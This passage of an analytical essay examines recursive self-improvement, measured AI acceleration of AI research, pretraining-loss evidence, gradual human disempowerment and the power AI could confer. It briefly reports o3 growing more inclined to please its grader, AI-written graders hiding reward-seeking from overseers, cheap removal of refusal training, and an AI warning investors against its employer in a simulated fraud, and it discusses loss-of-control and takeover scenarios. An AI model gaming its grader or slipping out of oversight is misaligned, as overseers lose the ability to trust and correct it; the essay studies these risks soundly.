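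People also disagree about whether progress has to speed up to count as recursive self-improvement. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in a note also called *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found that some use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for growth that accelerates or needs no people. Removing people from a laboratory wouldn't guarantee acceleration, because good ideas could become harder to find, and progress could also speed up with many people still working there.

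### Why a small lead might grow

Buterin told 80,000 Hours in a 2024 interview that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, whoever is slightly ahead gets further ahead. In the worst case he feared, somebody makes a sudden leap, such as finding a way to increase computing power a hundredfold, and uses it to find all the other improvements before anyone else.

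To illustrate the difference with a simple model, suppose an AI's capability A grows at the rate dA/dt = A^p, where p measures how strongly capability feeds back into progress. The leader starts with a capability of 1.1 and the follower with 1.0.

| Strength of feedback | Leader's capability at time t | Ratio of leader to follower |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | (√1.1 + t/2)² | Shrinks to about 1.02 by time 10 |
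| p = 1 | 1.1 × e^t | Stays at 1.1 |
| p = 2 | 1 / (1/1.1 − t) | About 1.8 at time 0.8, and 11 at time 0.9 |

When p = 2, the leader's capability becomes infinite just after time 0.9. Real growth would reach some limit first, but economists call this kind of runaway growth an intelligence explosion.

In all three cases, the follower reaches any given level between 0.09 and 0.10 units of time after the leader. If a unit is five years, the delay stays at about six months. But with strong feedback, the leader can do far more in those six months. This helps explain why Kokotajlo thought that a well-behaved AI six months behind would probably lose, while people who expect slower growth find such a lead unimpressive.

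In the model, each group learns only from its own AI. In practice, researchers publish ideas and change jobs, and spies steal secrets, all of which shorten the delay. Buterin's hope that many groups will have strong defensive AI depends on such leaks or on deliberate sharing, unless p is fairly low.

### How much AI research AI does

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent in early 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. A typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude as they would have without AI, and the company thinks the real figure was somewhat lower. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued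 that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise in code implies that coding agents at least doubled researchers' productivity.

Claude is best at reaching goals that someone else has set. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

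Choosing what to do next is harder to measure. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Because the test used only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, it does not show that Claude has better judgement overall. Anthropic says that people are still better at deciding which problems matter and which results to trust.

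METR tried to check Anthropic's progress from the inside. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations. Outsiders therefore know that AI does a lot of the work, but have few ways to determine how much it speeds up the research.

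### Estimating the feedback

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to find out whether AI research has passed the point where p = 1. In their version, A is the efficiency of training methods, meaning how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. If a 1% gain in efficiency speeds up further discoveries by more than 1%, with the same staff and hardware, progress accelerates by itself.

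Past progress cannot settle this. The computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years. But over much of that period, laboratories were also expanding their staff and hardware very quickly, and nobody knows how much progress they would have made otherwise. Cunningham and colleagues therefore estimated the feedback in steps:

1. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that a given proportional increase in effort eventually produces an equal increase in efficiency.
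2. Multiplying efficiency by 2.72 raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, by about 6.5 points.
3. For the cycle to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must multiply research effort by at least 2.72. This requires a gain of roughly 15% for each point.
4. Anthropic's models gained about 16 points after February 2025, when AI was giving engineers little measurable help. If they now make researchers four times as productive, the gain is about 9% a point, and 6.5 points multiply effort by only about 1.8.

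By this estimate p is below 1, and any lead should shrink unless something else widens it. The fourfold figure is probably too high, so p is probably even lower. However, the 9% is an average, and if the whole gain had come during the last nine points, it would be about 17% a point, enough for acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising. They note that in the first half of 2026, the share of OpenAI's research computing that went to running its own coding AI grew a hundredfold.

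Even if p rises above 1, it may not stay there. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Eliminating that process's computing needs would double efficiency, and then progress would stall. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps in an orchard but picks only the low-hanging fruit.

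Experiments may be another bottleneck, because even a thousand clever researchers have to wait for chips to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses ten years of data from four leading laboratories to estimate how far thinking can replace computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Automated researchers could be good at choosing data, since they can train a small model on each candidate dataset and see which does best. But the supply of text is limited, and Patel and Han did not test whether text written by AI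 can extend it. They also suspect that careful selection matters less for large models.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining loss, a new kind of evidence about the pace of progress (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each fragment that actually came next. A model that always gave the right fragment a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a 60% chance would have a loss of 0.51.

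*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, analyses OpenAI's tests of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The typical probability that the models assigned to the correct fragment of code rose by about 2% a year at the earlier rate and about 17% a year at the later rate. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown, since each further gain usually takes much more computing power than the last.

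METR left open whether AI had begun to speed up its own development, and discussed what further data would help to identify the cause. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the test sample was small and that the company had changed how it divides text into fragments, which may affect comparisons with older models. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the graph was an artefact of the measurement.

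The figures also show very little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so the recent pace looks fast partly because the earlier pace was slow. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the ordinary explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once, on hardware that had grown in the meantime. If gw is right, the rapid fall should end when the backlog of research runs out, whereas strong feedback should keep it going. Two or three more models may be enough to show which is happening.

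Loss also doesn't capture much of what makes a model useful. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, mostly because of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Anthropic's models began improving faster about a year after OpenAI's did. In a 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist questioned whether AI doing research explained this later acceleration, since Anthropic might simply have adopted the same kind of training later. Coding agents were too weak to explain OpenAI's earlier acceleration.

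Pachocki wants companies to pace themselves by agreeing on a series of limits on loss. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's own loss curve. He wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", but he thought a limit on loss would have drawbacks. A company that could not improve its pretraining would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, the stage at which Højmark and colleagues saw o3 become more inclined to please its grader.

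### Narayanan's four dimensions

Many people expect self-improvement to lead almost automatically to AGI and then to superintelligence. Narayanan thinks this conflates four kinds of progress, none of which implies any of the others. He compares them to the islands of Hawaii, which explorers can call by one name from a distance but have to tell apart as they approach.

| Kind of progress | Narayanan's view |
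|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | A company could achieve it in the laboratory, and it might greatly improve qualities that software can measure, such as speed |
| Human-like ability | Still a long way off, partly because AI lacks human creativity |
| Economic value | Current models are already capable enough, but using them fully will take decades |
| Superintelligence | Many tasks have limits that no intelligence can remove, and people with AI tools can stay ahead of AI acting alone |

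He gives weather forecasting as an example of a task with a natural limit. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow over time, so no forecaster, however clever, can precisely predict next year's weather. He and Kapoor had argued before that many tasks are like this. If so, rapid growth in A would bring less power over the world, since an AI could become a thousand times better at designing AI but only slightly better at predicting elections.

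Narayanan's argument about human-like ability depends on the difference between tasks whose results are easy to check and tasks whose results are not. AI improves quickly at the first kind because it can try many times and learn from its successes. He calls creativity "the epitome of an unverifiable task" because nobody knows how to test for it. He also suggests that people, unlike current AI, improve their understanding of a problem while working on it, so they can sleep on it and return better equipped. Narayanan described these ideas as hypotheses, and his team has begun testing them by giving agents a few thousand dollars and research problems from papers that are finished but not yet public.

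### The mathematics of late 2026

In the same keynote, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great "Eureka moments" of science, in which somebody connects two apparently unrelated fields. He allowed for a few exceptions, such as some of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Within five months, AI had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. An OpenAI model, which gw thinks was GPT-6.2 Astra or a model with the same pretraining, had also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion. Epoch AI's *GPT-5 mini*, a page of test results, lists a best score of 100% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematical problems, compared with 12% for GPT-5 mini, a small model from August 2025.

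These results count against his description of creativity. Mathematicians had worked on both problems for generations, so a solution almost certainly needed ideas they had missed. Yet anyone with enough training, or a proof checker, can verify a finished proof. A task can therefore require creativity and still be easy to check, and AI can make progress on it without a test for creativity itself.

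They fit his broader argument quite well. AI solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics without transforming the economy or becoming able to do everything people do. Cunningham and colleagues had described much the same possibility in September: a "narrow" acceleration in mathematics, programming and other work that is easy to check, with much slower progress elsewhere.

For self-improvement, the important question is whether AI research is more like mathematics or medicine. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects a similar burst of discoveries in training methods as early as 2027. A new training method is easier to test than a drug because a researcher can train a small model with it in hours. But it is harder to test than a proof because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and a full-sized test can take months of computing. Anthropic ran into this problem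 in April 2026, when its agents were studying whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers, while two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. But the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to the models Anthropic uses in its products.

### Improving AI together

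Weston and Foerster, who work at Meta, propose aiming for "co-improvement" instead of AI that improves itself alone. Developers would train AI to be a good research partner, much as they have trained it to write code. People and AI would choose problems together, design experiments and work out why a method failed. The people would become better researchers too. Weston and Foerster call the eventual result co-superintelligence. Narayanan ended his keynote by using the same word for his hope that people with AI will outperform AI alone.

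Weston and Foerster argue that this would be safer because people could change direction at every step and might notice if the AI had misunderstood what they wanted. They argue that it would also be faster because people and AI are currently good at different things. That is plausible in 2026, when AI can run an experiment much faster than a person but is less reliable at deciding which experiment is worth running.

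Co-improvement's advantage in speed may not last. Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to surpass people on every measure in the long run. If humans choose the research directions and this takes up 5% of a team's time, the team can work at most 20 times as fast, however good AI becomes at the rest. A rival that lets AI choose the directions doesn't face this limit. Buterin defines superintelligence as starting when human participation no longer adds anything productive, and from then on co-improvement would be the slower method.

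The ceiling is an advantage for d/acc because it would limit the feedback just when p might otherwise rise above 1, giving other groups time to catch up and build defences. But a company would accept the ceiling only if it valued safety over speed or if its competitors had to accept it too, so co-improvement would eventually need agreements like the one Pachocki proposes.

### Whether self-improvement makes AI an agent

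The growth model does not refer to goals. People have long used machine tools to make more accurate machine tools, and engineers design computer chips on computers. Cunningham and colleagues note that if self-improvement only means that a technology contributes to its own progress, nearly every technology qualifies. Claude's work on training code is self-improvement of this kind, since Anthropic sets the target and can change it. If the company asked for lower memory use instead, there is no sign that Claude would keep trying to increase speed.

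Improvement that people steer therefore does not turn a tool into a competitor, even if it is very fast. But self-improvement could affect agency indirectly. An AI that chose its successor's training data, wrote the grader and judged the results could pass on aims nobody intended, such as a wish to please graders. The successor might then have the lasting goals that a coding agent lacks. Højmark and colleagues could detect reward-seeking in o3 because people had designed the experiment and controlled what each copy believed. If a laboratory left both training and testing to AI, people might not notice reward-seeking.

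Whether people are steering enough depends on what they still understand. A researcher who chooses between ten plans that an AI has written and ranked may have less influence than the job title suggests, like the manager with six seconds for each email. Narayanan has a similar worry about automatic peer review. He argues that if AI both does research and judges which research is good, people give up control over the direction of progress. Companies could reach that point gradually, by handing over one more kind of decision with each new model.

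## Loss of human control without an independent AI agent

An AI that pursues lasting goals against people's wishes would be a good reason to treat AI as an exception. But people could also lose control even if every AI obeys its owner. This might happen gradually, as states and companies stop needing people's work. Or AI might give too much power to whoever uses it.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that a series of ordinary advances in AI could leave people "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". No AI has to seize power for this to happen. Their argument has six steps:

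1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people's interests tolerably well.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, the systems have less need to keep people content.
4. The systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more efficiently than human staff do.
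5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to change laws, for example.
6. If all the systems drift in the same direction, people may permanently lose their influence over them.

The argument's unusual claim is that institutions keep treating people well because they depend on people's work. But plantation owners depended entirely on slaves' work and treated them appallingly. This dependence helps people only where they can withhold their work or take it elsewhere.

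Suppose a government cares only about its revenue and takes 35% of all income in tax. New schools cost $10 billion and eventually raise people's wages by $40 billion, so the government gets back $14 billion and builds them. Then AI takes over most paid work, and the same schools would raise wages by only $4 billion. The government would get back $1.4 billion and lose $8.6 billion. If it instead built data centres that added $40 billion to AI companies' profits, it would still get back $14 billion.

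No AI disobeys anyone in this example. Real governments also answer to voters, who could insist on the schools. But the government would then be funding them as a favour rather than an investment, and a strike by the people who wanted them would hardly affect its budget.

Oil-funded states offer a rough test, since they too can fund themselves without taxing wages. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI by the token, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend a lot of oil money on their citizens while giving them little say in politics. They are better evidence that people can lose influence and stay comfortable. Norway is a partial counterexample, because it became rich from oil and remained a democracy. But it was a democracy long before it found oil, and it still taxes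 wages heavily. *Position* recommends passing the token tax early, while governments still have a reason to look after their citizens.

### Owners, voters and strikers

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects that people who stop earning wages can still own assets. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AIs do earn wages, governments can tax them at more than 50%. Davidson expects power to become concentrated in a few people's hands, which he considers a serious risk, but he doubts that all humans would lose power. He guesses that if researchers had solved alignment, the loss of all human power would be a tenth as likely as extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

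One reply is that ownership depends on a state that enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely on shares has no other income if they are lost. Kulveit and colleagues warn about shifting the burden from one system to another in this way. If people relied on the state to redistribute AI's profits, their dependence on it would be greatest at a time when it had the least need for them.

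Formal ownership can also outlast control. Britain's tax office collects money in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it. British kings knew they were losing power, however. Parliament's supporters beheaded one and drove another into exile, which looks more like an ordinary takeover than a gradual one.

Davidson also expects the leaders of the main countries and AI companies to notice what is happening, because they could ask truthful AI advisers. These leaders would be few enough to agree on a remedy, and a gradual problem would give them time. This is a good reason to doubt that the most powerful people would lose control. It is less reassuring for everyone else, who would be losing some of their ways to respond, such as strikes. Davidson says the warnings could fail because people might prefer AIs that play down distant risks, which would let them keep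 profiting with a clear conscience.

He also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, given how selfish and incompetent people can be. He thinks refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake if AI were well aligned. Buterin would probably disagree, since he objects to the Culture.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes it worse but leave out feedback that might stop it, especially organised resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička points out that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were. He also expects the results to differ between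 Europe, China and the United States. He uses "social singularity" to mean a major social upheaval that the mere expectation of superintelligence could cause before anyone builds it.

Jedlička is surely right that people would resist. But the writers had leverage because the studios needed scripts, and a studio that could make films without writers would have less reason to negotiate. Kulveit and colleagues assume that a state with AI-equipped security forces could contain a revolt. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, while institutions still depend on the people resisting.

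### Companies and states as artificial agents

When Buterin complained that the Minds control everything in the Culture, Nielsen answered that people already live under forces much larger than themselves. He cited *The Organization Man*, William Whyte's 1956 book about employees who adapted their lives to large companies. He also thinks anyone who justifies building superintelligence by asking "but what if China did it first?" has already surrendered a good deal of agency to something superhuman.

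The political theorist David Runciman developed a similar comparison in *The Handover* (2023). States and corporations can own property, borrow money and make decisions that no single member would have made, and they can outlive everyone who works for them. Runciman treats their rise as a first singularity, centuries before any that AI might bring. If he is right, people have long lived with artificial agents stronger than any individual and have learned to restrain these agents with laws and elections. AI would then resemble states and corporations more than a new apex species.

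Nielsen is puzzled that the existing members behave as well as they do. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about East Germans, yet it treats him much better. The usual explanations are that Apple cannot imprison anybody and that its customers can leave. Nielsen finds both largely unconvincing, partly because living without Apple, Google and Microsoft altogether is so hard.

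Another explanation is that these organisations consist of people. A company can do only what its staff can think of and are willing to carry out, and an employee who objects can resign or tell a journalist. Kulveit and colleagues apply this argument to states, which need officials and police who will follow orders. Buterin had made the same point about armies in 2023. A dictator has to persuade soldiers to fight, but "if armies are robots, this check disappears completely".

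Human staff are not a very reliable check on a company. The East India Company employed many people and still conquered much of India. Courts, regulators and competitors also restrain companies, and could continue to do so after a company replaced its employees with AI. But they would be weaker checks if they had also replaced their own people with AI, or if nobody inside the company was willing to give them evidence.

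AI workers might sometimes act as a check on their employer, as GPT-5.5 did when it warned investors in one run of a simulated fraud. But an employer who disliked this could choose a more obedient model. Obedience makes an AI a good tool, but it would also make a million AI officials more useful to a tyrant than a million human ones.

Comparing AI with companies and states shows that powerful artificial agents are not new. But the comparison is less useful as reassurance, because these earlier agents all needed people to act. Replacing those people with AI could make existing institutions much harder to control, even if the AI had no aims of its own.

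### The power that AI confers

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) argues that an entirely obedient artificial superintelligence (ASI) could do enormous damage on behalf of Vladimir Putin or a doomsday cult. He thinks it matters little "whether the ASI has an operator or operates itself". In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) locates the underlying problem in "the power conferred by the machines", whether people or out-of-control machines wield it. This is his main worry, and it does not depend on anyone losing a job.

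Nielsen's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s and tried to bring about the end of the world. Police found enough of the nerve gas sarin to kill over four million people, but the cult's attacks killed dozens. Nielsen fears that superintelligence would give such groups the competence they have mostly lacked. A developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, but in an experiment he cites, researchers undid this kind of training in an openly available model for a few hundred dollars.

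Nielsen is particularly concerned about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could destroy civilisation. Nobody knows of one, but nature has surprised experts before. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) recalls that the designers of a 1954 American nuclear test expected an explosion of 6 megatons but got 15, because a form of lithium they had thought inert took part in the reaction. A superintelligence that made discoveries a hundred times faster might find worse surprises before institutions could prepare for them.

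Nielsen rejects some readers' interpretations that AI will not go rogue or that only human misuse matters. He finds a rogue superintelligence plausible, but in the 2026 essay he calls loss of control "a special case of too much concentrated destructive power". He therefore reaches the unpopular conclusion that alignment research, by making AI pleasant and reliable enough to sell, speeds up the development of dangerous abilities that others can then use without the safeguards. He compares aligning an AI to making matches safe, whereas societies control fire mostly through building materials, inspections and fire brigades. The United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on these measures by 2014.

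Nielsen's argument depends heavily on whether recipes for ruin exist. He thinks they probably do, but admits that this rests largely on intuition, which varies with people's training. His argument also applies to anything that greatly accelerates science, so AI is exceptional mainly in how much it could accelerate it. He may also understate the importance of who holds the power. A government with a terrible weapon usually wants its own citizens to survive, which gives its enemies a way to deter it. That kind of deterrence would not work on a cult that wants the world to end, and it might not work on a rogue AI. Even so, he is right that control over an AI protects people only from the things its controller does not want to do.

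### Whether tools that involve people would help

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes Bales's account of three ways AI could disempower people. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, AI undermines people's ability to get what they want, and in disenfranchisement, it plays the key role in deciding humanity's future. Domination seems to require an AI agent, but obedient systems could bring about the other two. An AI agent with goals opposed to people's is therefore enough to justify treating AI differently, but it isn't necessary, and much of the danger would remain even if developers built only tools.

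Buterin could reply that the right kind of tool also helps here. He argued in 2023 that involving people at each step of a decision reduces the temptation to leave the planning to AI. If officials use AI as a mecha suit, every decision still passes through a person who can refuse an unlawful order.

A tax office might employ 1,000 clerks who each decide 100 cases in a 40-hour week. If AI lets each clerk decide 2,000, the office needs only 50 clerks. A person still makes every decision, but in 72 seconds instead of 24 minutes. A minister who wants to ruin an opponent has to find a willing clerk among 50 people, whom he can select carefully, and the other 950 can no longer threaten to strike. Using AI as a "mecha suit" keeps human judgement in the office, but removes most of the people whose cooperation the minister once needed.

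The remaining clerks may also have less influence than they appear to. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. Such a team could outperform people working without AI even if its output reflected human values less well. Giving the clerks more time for each case would help, but the office would lose much of the saving that led it to adopt AI. For reasons like this, Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI's role as stopgaps.

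Nielsen doubts that closer links between people and machines would solve his problem either. A brain interface that makes people much more capable would do the same for dangerous people, and the company that supplies it might gain influence over what its users think. He adds that technology tends to give power to those who make it, even when it is open source. He could in principle rewrite his web browser, but in practice he has to accept what its developers give him.

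D/acc's other aim, spreading power, is a better answer to gradual disempowerment. If most people owned AI that earned money and acted for them, ownership could replace some of the bargaining power they had as workers. But wide ownership could make Nielsen's problem worse, since it takes only one owner to use a recipe for ruin. He considers d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist, but only "a good start" if they do. D/acc's supporters would have to spread the income and everyday benefits of AI without spreading its most destructive abilities, which is difficult because publishing a model's weights spreads both.
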